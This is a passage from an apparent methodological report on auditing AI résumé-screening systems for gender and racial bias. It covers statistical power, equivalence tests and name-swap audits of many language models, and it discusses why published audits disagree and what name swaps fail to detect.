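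Here $p_d$ is the share of discordant pairs and $\Delta$ is the net gap. For a 5% significance threshold and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 and $z_\beta$ is 0.84. If 5.8% of pairs are discordant, as with GPT-3.5-turbo, and the gap is 2 percentage points, the numerator is $(0.472 + 0.202)^2 = 0.454$. Dividing by $0.02^2$ gives a required sample of about 1,100 pairs.

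| Discordant pairs | Pairs needed for a 2-point gap | Pairs needed for a half-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 450 | 7,200 |
| 5.8% | 1,100 | 18,200 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 62,800 |

Detecting a gap a quarter of the size takes about 16 times as many pairs. Noise also increases the number of pairs needed, because every random flip adds to the discordant share. An auditor who can see scores or average several runs of each version will usually need fewer applications.

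These figures assume one test and independent pairs. The Bonferroni threshold for fourteen tests raises them by about 80%, and reusing résumés raises them further. The auditor can estimate the discordant share from a small pilot. The free program G*Power does the calculation from that share and the ratio of $b$ to $c$, as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains.

### Planted disparities and negative controls

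The formula cannot reveal a mistake in the software or a name that never reached the model. An auditor can find such faults by adding a disparity of known size and checking that the audit recovers it. Morla and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple program that deducted 25 points from Black women's names, and confirmed that their software detected the penalty. They also ran a program that treated everyone alike, for which every measure had to be zero. But the 25-point penalty is about ten times the largest group difference they report as significant (2.67 points), so detecting it does not show that they could have detected a small bias.

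Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in their medical triage rankings. Their method estimated the disparities of 0.25 and 0.50 as 0.19 and 0.48, both clearly different from zero. It estimated those of 0.05 and 0.10 as 0.03 and 0.08, with intervals that included zero. They acknowledge that the method was unreliable at the sizes in dispute. An auditor should plant the smallest disparity that would matter to her, repeat this many times with different random draws, and count how often her test detects it.

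Altering the outputs tests only the calculations, so Yang and colleagues also tested the inputs. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the model whether the patient was male. The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, so the models were picking up the change.

A negative control is a comparison that should show no gap. Yang and colleagues asked the same question after adding one year to the patient's age. For the smaller model, one of the five measures was barely significant (p = 0.046), which sometimes happens by chance in five tests. Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised lists with no racial contrast served the same purpose. If a negative control shows gaps more often than the significance threshold allows, the auditor should not trust the gaps between real groups until she has found the cause.

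### Showing that a gap is small

A non-significant result does not show that a system is unbiased. Suppose an auditor tests 500 pairs and 5.8% are discordant, with half of those favoring each group. The estimated gap is zero, but the 95% interval runs from about −2.1 to +2.1 percentage points. If the true gap were 2 points, an audit of this size would miss it more than half the time. Smaller audits miss real gaps more often, so a vendor could make a non-significant result more likely by testing fewer pairs.

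An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual version, called two one-sided tests. The auditor chooses a margin $\varepsilon$, the smallest gap that would matter, and starts from the assumption that the true gap is at least that large:

$$H_0: |\mu_1 - \mu_2| \geq \varepsilon$$

She rejects this assumption only if the data rule out a gap of $\varepsilon$ in either direction. At the 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), which tests whether a detector is equally accurate for different groups of speakers, is stricter and requires the whole 99% interval to lie within 2 percentage points of zero. Vohra and Ravikiran use the 90% test for their bounds on the gaps in ratings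 and rankings.

A test for a significant gap and a test for equivalence, meaning a gap too small to matter, can give different results, as the racial gaps in Gao and colleagues' data show. With an equivalence margin of half a point, Llama-3.3-70B passes because its 95% interval, −0.40 to +0.07, lies within the margin. GPT-oss-120b also has no significant gap, but its interval extends to −0.61, so its result is inconclusive. With a margin of one point, Gemma-4-31B passes even though its gap is highly significant, because its interval is −0.87 to −0.47. Gemma does respond to the names, but the average effect is smaller than an auditor using that margin cares about.

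Showing equivalence takes slightly more data than detecting a gap the same size as the equivalence margin. If 5.8% of pairs are discordant and the true gap is zero, the auditor needs about 1,240 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within 2 percentage points of zero, and about 19,900 pairs to show that it is within half a point.

An auditor should choose the margin before seeing the data and should take the selection rate into account. If an employer shortlists half of all applicants, a gap of 2 percentage points means 50% against 48%, an impact ratio of 0.96. If the employer shortlists one in ten, the same gap means 10% against 8%, an impact ratio of 0.80, which is the threshold in the four-fifths rule.

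## What audits of language models have found

Some audits of language models report bias against women or Black applicants, some report bias in their favour, and some find no bias. The audits can seem to disagree more than they do because their headline figures measure different things.

### A share of statistical tests

Perhaps the best-known figure, that language models favor White names 85% of the time, comes from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), an audit of three embedding models built on a small open language model. The researchers put 80 first names on 554 résumés from nine occupations, with 20 names each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. For every job description, they selected the 10% of résumés that matched it best. For each model and occupation, they used a chi-square test of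 whether Black and White names made up equal shares of the selection.

Testing each of three models on nine occupations gives 27 tests. White names had a statistically significant lead in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. No whole number of tests out of 27 gives 8.6%, so the percentages for race may come from a larger set. Men's names led in 51.9% of the tests and women's names in 11.1%, with no significant difference in the other 37%.

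The 85.1% therefore measures neither the share of selected candidates who had White names nor how much a Black name hurt anyone's chances. Even a tiny lead can be statistically significant in a large enough sample. For accountants, pairing each of 133 résumés with 80 names makes 10,640 versions, and selecting a tenth of these for each of 99 job descriptions gives about 105,000 selections. With a chi-square test that treats the selections as independent, a split of 50.4% to 49.6% would count as a preference.

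Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* nevertheless reported that White names "got top rankings 85 percent of the time". It also reported that the models preferred men's names nearly 90% of the time, apparently by counting every test that women's names did not win as a win for men. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) similarly write in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* that, compared with White men's names, Black men's names "were selected 0% of the time". That figure means that White men's names had a significant lead in all 27 tests, but Black men's names could still have made up a large share of the selections.

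The result also depends on the choice of names. In the main experiment, the researchers chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they used White names about as common as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names leading in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%.

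Neither set of names isolates race. The first mixes race with how common a name is, while the second includes White names such as Ethel, Mildred and Wilbert, which suggest an older applicant. The name frequencies are also rough, because "May", "Hope" and "Grant" are ordinary words as well as names.

### Differences of less than half a point

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs in five US states. They drew the work histories, education and skills at random and gave each résumé one name, so they compared group averages instead of two versions of the same résumé.

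Women scored 0.45 points higher than men on average. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. The higher scores of Black women largely offset the lower scores of Black men, so the overall gap between Black and White candidates was only 0.07 points, and an audit that tested race alone would have missed most of the effect.

GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so its average penalty of 0.3 points for Black men probably fell unevenly. For example, about 6% of them could have lost five points and the rest none. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of candidates would pass. Compared with White men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass, White women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely. The impact ratio between Black men and Black women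 would be about 0.9, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

In the version published in 2025, An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70B. All five models gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower ones, according to the researchers' own summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

### A choice between "Mr. X" and "Ms. X"

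In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) tested six small open models using job advertisements without résumés. For each of 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job portal, they asked the models whether the employer should interview Mr. X or Ms. X, who were equally qualified. They write in their abstract that most of the models tend to favour men, but three of the six chose the woman more often. They also repeated the experiment with the candidates in the opposite order. The table shows how often each model chose the woman, excluding refusals.

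| Model | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Granite | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |

On average, three models favour women and two favour men. Ministral seemed to reject women almost without exception, but it was choosing by position.

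Llama-3.1 gave nearly the same overall result in both orders, so its choices for different occupations are more informative. It chose the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs. Across broad occupational groups, its rate of choosing women correlated at 0.84 with how often employers explicitly asked for a woman. The prompt gave only the candidates' genders, so these results show which jobs the model associates with women, not how it would treat a woman's résumé.

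The choice also varied greatly with instructions unrelated to the job. Llama-3.1 chose the woman in 11% of the cases where it made a choice when told to adopt a disagreeable personality, and in 95% when told to adopt one very open to new experience.

### Fourteen models with the same prompt

Gao and colleagues tested more models than the other three audits did, using pairs built from 6,006 real job postings. All fourteen models made yes-or-no decisions on the 24,024 pairs that differed in race, and thirteen also judged 48,048 pairs that differed in gender. In the table, positive gaps favour White names or men, negative gaps favour Black names or women, and asterisks mark gaps significant after correcting for the number of models.

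| Model | Flip rate (race) | Racial gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.8% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.4% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.7% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| GPT-oss-120b | 11.7% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9.5% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 8.1% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 6.9% | −0.40 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
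| Gemma-4-31B | 2.3% | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1% | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 9.2% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.6% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GLM-5.1 | 5.9% | −1.60* | −0.67* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.2% | −3.01* | −0.84* |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names and men. None of the later models significantly favoured White names or men. After the correction, seven of them favoured Black names and nine favoured women.

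GPT-3.5-turbo's decision flipped in favour of the White name in 953 pairs and in favour of the Black name in 443, a net difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12% of 24,024. Llama-3.1-8B changed its decision much more often, in 3,643 pairs. Of these, 1,460 favoured the White name and 2,183 the Black name, and the difference of 723 pairs makes up the 3.01-point gap. Because flips in opposite directions cancel out, the number of Llama decisions that changed with the name was about five times the net difference. Gao and colleagues did not test any benign edits, so it is unclear how many of these decisions would have flipped after any small change to the text.

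Claude 3 Haiku advanced about 25% of candidates in the gender test, so a gap of 5.80 points means it advanced about 22% of men and 28% of women. The impact ratio for men is 0.79, the only result in the table below the four-fifths line. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of candidates, and its racial gap gives an impact ratio of 0.98.

GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt. The paper does not explain this difference, so comparing the model's race and gender gaps requires particular caution.

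### Why the audits disagree

The age of the models cannot explain all the disagreement, because GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women in An and colleagues' audit and men in Gao and colleagues'. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier audits of the same 2023 version of ChatGPT, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias in résumé screening while the other found neither.

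Vohra and Ravikiran point out that published audits differ in their models, applications, signals and measures all at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one choice. Experiments that change one feature and hold the rest constant provide better evidence.

Wilson and Caliskan's experiment with name frequency shows that the choice of names can reverse the direction of a result, at least for embedding models. The amount of other text also matters. When they cut the résumés down to a name and a job title, women's names led in 33.3% of the tests instead of 11.1%, while the figure for men's names stayed the same. Nobody appears to have tested whether the choice of names explains why An and colleagues and Gao and colleagues got opposite results for gender.

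An audit's result can depend on the question format and on the outcome the auditor asks about. Rozado found a clear preference for women when models chose between two CVs but almost none when they rated the same CVs separately. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them. An audit of only one of these outcomes would miss the opposite bias in the other.

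An and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a score, while Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes-or-no answer. This difference might explain why their findings disagree, but their résumés and prompts also differed. An and colleagues' results held when they added full job advertisements to the prompt, with and without an equal opportunity statement.

When a model has a résumé to read, occupation seems to affect the size of the gender gap more than its direction. An and colleagues found higher scores for women both in jobs with many female workers and in jobs with few. Hoffstedde and colleagues found that models favoured women in both finance and healthcare, slightly more in finance. In *JobFair* (2024), an earlier audit of ten models, seven scored men significantly lower in at least one industry, and the bias against men was strongest in healthcare. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that occupation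 mattered more, but their models had no résumés. Giving the same models the same jobs with and without résumés would directly test whether this explains the difference.

Similar score differences can also look large or small when audits report them in standard deviations, because the result depends on how much scores vary within each group. *Fairness Is Not Enough* reports some effects of more than two standard deviations in scores from 1 to 100, and attributes the largest partly to models that gave almost the same score every time. If scores within a group have a standard deviation of half a point, a one-point difference counts as two standard deviations.

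No study appears to have rerun the conflicting GPT-3.5 audits with repeated queries and benign edits, so it is unknown how much of their disagreement is due to noise.

### Whether post-training explains the reversal

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in this second stage, called post-training, explain their results. In their account, the 2023 model reproduced the bias in its training text, later models favoured Black candidates, and the newest are moving towards neutrality. They present this as a hypothesis and did not compare any model before and after post-training.

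The data are weak evidence of a trend across generations because they include only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo. Anything peculiar to that model looks like an effect of its age. For example, it advanced a larger share of candidates than any other model, which could have affected the gap. To establish a trend, researchers would need to test several 2023 models from different companies with the same prompt.

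The later models do not move steadily towards neutrality either. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, has no significant gap, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, from April 2026, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

Gao and colleagues also note that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, and take this as a sign of a common cause in post-training. But this pattern depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Across the thirteen models with both results, the correlation between the racial and gender gaps is 0.31, and it falls to −0.07 when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

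*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) examined six models on three tasks and found that every gender bias it detected favoured women. It suggests overcorrection during safety training as one possible explanation, and says a clean test would compare a pre-trained model with its post-trained version.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found small demographic effects in pre-trained models, while the post-trained versions were far more sensitive to applicants' identities. Post-training shifted the models' internal representation of disability towards lower hiring odds and their representations of gender and race towards higher odds.

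*Monocultural Biases* (2026) found smaller changes for race and gender, and they were less consistent across models. On average, post-training made models 1.1% to 1.5% more likely to call back Black and female applicants. The change for age was more consistent, with eight of ten models shifting against older applicants. Overcorrection by developers in favour of disadvantaged groups does not seem to explain these results on its own, since one would expect it to benefit older and disabled applicants too.

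Two other studies found that post-training changed less. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), the biases that small open models acquired in pre-training largely persisted after training on human preferences. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured the expertise and reading level of models' answers to people from different groups. Post-training generally raised the expertise of the answers but left the order of the groups much the same. The study did not test hiring, so it is only indirect evidence about résumé screening.

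The before-and-after comparisons are good evidence that post-training can shift hiring decisions in favour of Black and female applicants, but they do not show that post-training caused the difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and later models. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been post-trained, so post-training could explain the difference only if developers had changed how they do it. Testing this would require versions of one model that differ only in whether they were post-trained with methods from 2023 or with later ones.

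### Newer models and commercial products

The most recent audits, by Vohra and Ravikiran and by Roy and colleagues, found little bias. Vohra and Ravikiran tested models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. No published hiring audit appears to cover the leading models released in the last months of 2026.

Evidence about commercial hiring products is scarcer because, as Wilson and Caliskan (2024) note, outside researchers often cannot access them. Wilson and Caliskan mention one audit that researchers carried out with a vendor's cooperation. The audit found no adverse impact, but they warn that its assumptions make the result hard to generalise.

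*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares the purpose-built "Match Score" with general language models, and appears to come from Match Score's vendor. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.99 with Match Score, 0.86 with GPT-4o and 0.81 with Llama 4. But GPT-4o came closer to equal treatment on gender, with a ratio of 0.997 compared with 0.933 for Match Score.

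The paper attributes the language models' racial gaps to inherent bias, but it did not swap any names, so the gaps could also reflect differences between the applicants.

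## What a passed test leaves undetected

A hiring system that deletes names before scoring applications will pass a name-swap test no matter how it treats the rest of the application. It may still shortlist one group much less often than another, because other details also correlate with gender and race. Data on real applicants can reveal such a gap but do not explain it.

### How a system without names can produce a gap

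Without the names, the two versions of an application are identical, so the score shift is always zero. System one in the formal example also ignored gender and passed the swap test, but it shortlisted 50% of men and 16% of women.

The invented system that scored Anna's engineering application shows where such a gap comes from. It rewarded experience and deducted points for a career break, the word "women's" and a woman's name. Suppose the vendor now deletes all names. When a system simply adds up points, the gap between the average woman and the average man is

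$$\delta + \sum_j w_j\,(\bar{x}_j^{\,W} - \bar{x}_j^{\,M})$$

where $\delta$ is the effect of the name, $w_j$ is the number of points for feature $j$, and $\bar{x}_j^{\,W}$ and $\bar{x}_j^{\,M}$ are the averages of that feature among women and men.

| Feature | Points | Women | Men | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Experience | +5 per year | 8.0 years | 8.4 years | −2.0 |
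| Career break | −4 | 40% have one | 10% have one | −1.2 |
| The word "women's" | −3 | 20% use it once | 0% | −0.6 |
| **Total** | | | | **−3.8** |

A name swap measures only $\delta$, which is now zero, but the average woman still scores 3.8 points less than the average man. The employer may have a good reason to reward experience and a debatable reason to penalise career breaks, but can hardly defend penalising the word "women's".

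An auditor can test the break and the word by editing each one, but only if she thinks to. Correcting for a list of proxies in Barach's data, which did not concern hiring, narrowed the gap between groups but did not close it. Nobody can write a complete list of proxies for a language model, because the model may respond to phrasing, dialect or a combination of jobs.

### The same applications tested three ways

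Gaebler and colleagues calculated impact ratios, swapped names and removed names on the same set of applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, so the three methods can be compared directly. The district received 1,373 applications, and the researchers used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview. Of these applicants, 67% were women, 45% were Black, 39% were White and 10% were Hispanic. The district's files did not state race or gender, so the researchers coded both from the videos.

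On the real applications, the racial gap in GPT-3.5's ratings changed direction depending on the cutoff. The name swaps produced more consistent results. The eight models tended to rate women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones, though the racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. Gaebler and colleagues plot these gaps on a scale that extends to only a fifth of a standard deviation.

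When the researchers repeated the swaps on GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when they left out the interview transcripts, told the model to follow the federal guidelines on discrimination, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

The impact ratios and the name swaps gave conflicting results when a rating of 4 was enough to pass. White applicants passed more often than Black and Hispanic applicants at that cutoff, even though the model rated the same files slightly higher under Black and Hispanic names. If both results are real, something else in the applications must have caused the gap and outweighed the effect of the names. An auditor who only swapped names would have reported a small advantage for Black and Hispanic applicants, while one who only calculated the impact ratio at that cutoff would have reported a disadvantage. The ratios are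 imprecise, however, so the disadvantage may be due to chance.

Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs changed the ratings somewhat but left the impact ratios nearly the same. This would be expected if the names had only a small effect, because a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation changes a pass rate of 50% by only about 4 percentage points. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model responded to race or gender in the remaining text.

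A simple classifier could still predict race and gender from the redacted files. The researchers suggest that it may have relied on jobs held mostly by one gender, or on a dialect associated with one ethnic group. But because the classifier was trained to find race, its success shows only that a system could infer it, and GPT-3.5 may have rated the teachers without doing so.

In their closing discussion, Gaebler and colleagues imagine a model that removes names before it makes a recommendation. A name swap would correctly find that the name had no effect, but they think this would give only limited assurance, because the model could still penalise people for a race or gender it had inferred. They call the name swap "typically a conservative measure of disparate impact". That is true when the name and the rest of the file favour the same group, but when they favour different groups, as they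 may have done here, the swap can misidentify which group the model favours overall.

### Gender in the wording of a résumé

Before language models took over screening, researchers knew that removing names was not enough to eliminate bias. *Bias in Bios* (2019) tested classifiers that infer people's occupations from online biographies. It compared true positive rates for women and men, meaning the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier identified correctly. Deleting explicit signs of gender narrowed the gaps between women and men without reducing overall accuracy, but did not close them. The gaps followed the existing gender imbalance in each occupation.

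Such gaps can make an imbalance worse. Suppose that 15% of surgeons are women, and that a classifier recognises 70% of the male surgeons but only 50% of the female ones. A recruiter who searches for surgeons with this classifier will get a list that is 11% women.

A vendor can remove more than names from a resume. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) examined increasingly thorough removal, starting with names and email addresses, then words such as "waitress", then hobbies, then any feature that predicts gender. The last method altered the vectors representing the text to remove the component associated with gender. The paper weighed each step against screening accuracy, because many of the same words also describe a person's work, as "waitress" shows experience in restaurants.

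A résumé's wording can reveal the candidate's gender even when the careers described don't differ. *Automating inequality?*, published in *PNAS* in November 2026, describes an experiment in which language models wrote and screened résumés. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, or 60 for each combination of model and occupation. The researchers randomly chose which gender to state in the prompt. Elass's preregistered plan, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024), also included prompts that did not mention gender.

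After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the intended gender with 81% accuracy. Gender had been assigned at random, so this accuracy must come from the models writing differently about women and men, not from real differences in their careers.

Applicants now use such tools to write their résumés. Suppose a screening system receives no names but deducts 5 points from any résumé that the classifier would label as a woman's. If the classifier is equally accurate for both genders, 81% of women and 19% of men lose the points, and women score 3.1 points lower than men on average. A name swap on the finished résumés would not detect this, because both versions keep the writing tool's wording. To measure the effect, the auditor has to give the writing tool the same facts under each gender and submit both résumés to the screening system. If she is testing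 the screening system alone, these differences in wording are a flaw in her pairs.

The *PNAS* study also had the models score the résumés and recommend salaries. The average gender gap in the scores was near zero, but women scored lower in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones. In SMC España's collection of comments by outside experts, *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School puts the difference in scores at about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. He also reports that in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. That gap would give an impact ratio of 0.90 if half of the men passed, but 0.76 if only a fifth did.

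Carrasco Farré concludes that a model can appear fair on average without being fair in any occupation, because biases in different occupations can cancel out. He therefore recommends that auditors test each occupation separately. He also thinks this cancellation explains why earlier audits contradicted one another. It may explain some of the contradictions, but An and colleagues found higher scores for women both in jobs with many female workers and in jobs with few. Bot Mutiny reports that the results also varied between models, and that stating an applicant's gender did not always have the same effect as indicating it with a name.

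The experiment used English prompts, was set in the American labour market, and involved no real applicants. Giving the models more detail about education and experience reduced some of the differences in wording, so résumés based on full career histories may reveal less than the 81% accuracy suggests. Asking the models to be neutral barely reduced the bias, although Carrasco Farré reports that asking them to favour women changed the scores by more than 20%.

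### Four million real applications

Some screening systems use no text. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies pymetrics, a company that has job applicants play up to 16 short online games measuring traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Its input contained no name to swap, and pymetrics also tried to remove bias from each model.

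Bommasani and colleagues obtained 4,197,168 applications that 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. pymetrics had earlier published an analysis of its recommendations as a whole, which found no gap large enough to attract scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. The researchers got the same result when they pooled the data, but found adverse impact when they analysed each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of positions.

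| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled (White: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |

If each group had been recommended for those positions at the same rate as the most-recommended group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

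Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, explains how pooling results across jobs can hide a serious racial gap in every job. Its example is a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 500 Black and 500 White people apply for each job. The tool recommends 40% of the Black applicants and 60% of the White applicants for the finance job, and the reverse for the warehouse job. The impact ratio is 0.67 for each job, but the tool recommends half of each group overall, so the pooled ratio is 1. Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York City's guidance on its audit law appears to let vendors pool data from several employers in this way.

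The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and only about 40% of all applicants had done so. A gap is more likely to be statistically significant in a position with many applicants, which helps explain why a tenth of the positions received a quarter of the applications from Black applicants.

The test could also produce false alarms for any group, because it compares each group with whichever group did best in that position, and the best of several groups will often be ahead partly by luck. But only 0.8% of positions had adverse impact against Hispanic applicants, although the researchers tested nearly as many positions for them as for Black applicants (748 and 772). Luck is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 10.62%.

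Stanford HAI's summary is less careful than the paper. It describes the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but the figure is a share of their applications. It also says that the tools "increase racial bias". The data cannot show an increase, because nobody knows whom these employers would have chosen without the tools.

The same data show a problem that is not specific to any one group. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations. If each position had independently rejected the average share of applications, 41.8%, only about 3% of these people would have received none. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, where the employers did not share a single screening system, and they attribute the difference to many employers' reliance on the same vendor, whose models all assess an applicant from the same stored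 games.

The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models to find out whether they would have been rejected everywhere. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of the models. But a person who applied only to positions like those she had already chosen would need about 25 applications to reduce her risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. A name swap checks whether one system treats two versions of a person alike, so it would not detect that many employers are repeating one system's mistake.

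### Gaps that outcome data cannot explain

At least three explanations could produce the same gaps in recommendation rates at pymetrics. If a client's current employees were mostly White, its model might have learned to reward ways of playing the games that were common among those employees but irrelevant to the job. The games might instead measure something the job does require, and the Black applicants for that position might have had less of it on average. Or the gap might come from how an employer found applicants, for instance if it recruited experienced White applicants through referrals and inexperienced Black applicants through a careers fair.

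Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. They also could not tell whether a different model would have served the employers equally well with a smaller gap. They argue that a gap of this size justifies an investigation, which is a weaker claim than saying the models were unfair.

An auditor with access to a system that reads text can use real outcomes to find the positions with the largest gaps between women and men. She can then swap the names on applications for those positions to measure how much of each gap the names account for. If the swaps close little of a gap, she can edit likely proxies for gender one at a time. She can also compare women and men with similar experience, although any remaining difference may be due to a qualification she did not measure.

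The games contain no sign of race for her to edit. For a fully counterfactual test, she would need to know how a Black applicant would have played if that applicant had been White, which is even harder to model than a career. But the system always gives the same score for the same gameplay, so she could recalculate the recommendations, leaving out one game at a time, to see which games account for the gap. She would need data on employees' performance to tell whether those games measure something the job requires.

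### Whether the scores measure ability

A system that shortlists 20% of applicants at random would pass most of the tests discussed so far. Apart from chance variation, its average score shift and net gap are zero, and it shortlists every group at the same rate. It also satisfies equal opportunity, because it picks the same share of capable women as of capable men. Its flip rate is high, at 32%, but a benign edit produces the same rate. If the vendor made each random draw depend on the application's reference number, and the auditor kept that number the same in both versions, there would be no flips.

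A system's scores can be unaffected by candidates' names without being valid, that is, without reflecting how well people would do the job. In February 2026, Castleman and colleagues tested validity with pairs of résumés in which one candidate was known to be better qualified. Many of the language models they tested did not consistently choose that candidate. Two of the four models that Roy and colleagues tested also failed to choose the better candidate consistently when that candidate came first.

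Commercial products can have the same weakness. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, reports tests of two recruitment platforms. The same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts, and generic CVs written by AI scored higher than CVs written by people, even though the AI versions lacked obvious information. A name swap would miss this preference for AI-written CVs, because changing the name doesn't change whether a person or an AI wrote the CV.

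Poor validity can also make a biased system look better. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, that the cutoff is the average score under a man's name, and that the system deducts 2 points for a woman's name. It passes 50% of applications under men's names and 34% under women's. If the vendor adds random noise with a standard deviation of 12 points, the deduction is still 2 points, but the pass rate under women's names rises to 44%. The net gap shrinks from 16 points to 6 only because the scores depend mostly on the noise.

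An auditor can use the attribute-swap method as a basic check of validity by editing a qualification instead of a name. If deleting a required nursing licence lowers the score by 20 points and changing the name lowers it by 0.2, the system evidently responds to the application's content and the name matters very little. If neither edit changes the score, the lack of a name effect is no reason for confidence. Passing this check shows only that the system responds to an obvious requirement. To find out whether the scores predict performance, the employer has to compare them with how people did in the job, including some whom the system would have rejected.

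A model can be accurate by a doubtful standard. One trained to recognise people who resemble an employer's current staff may do so very well and still reproduce any bias in how those staff were hired.

### What recruiters do with the scores

In most companies a person makes the final choice, and the impact ratios at each stage multiply. Suppose a system passes 50% of men and 48% of women, an impact ratio of 0.96. Recruiters then interview 40% of the men who passed and 32% of the women, a ratio of 0.80. Overall, 20% of men and 15.4% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.77, although an audit of the software alone would have found almost no gap.

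Changing the ranking does not guarantee that who gets hired will change to match. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) ran simulated hiring tasks with data from TaskRabbit, a website where people hire freelancers for odd jobs. Participants generally chose under-represented candidates more often when the ranking algorithm was designed to move those candidates up the list, but the benefit depended heavily on the type of job and the candidates' profiles.

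People may also adopt a bias from the software that they would not have shown without it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates when they had no recommendations or when the recommendations showed no racial preference. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. An employer therefore cannot assume that a recruiter's review will correct a biased system.

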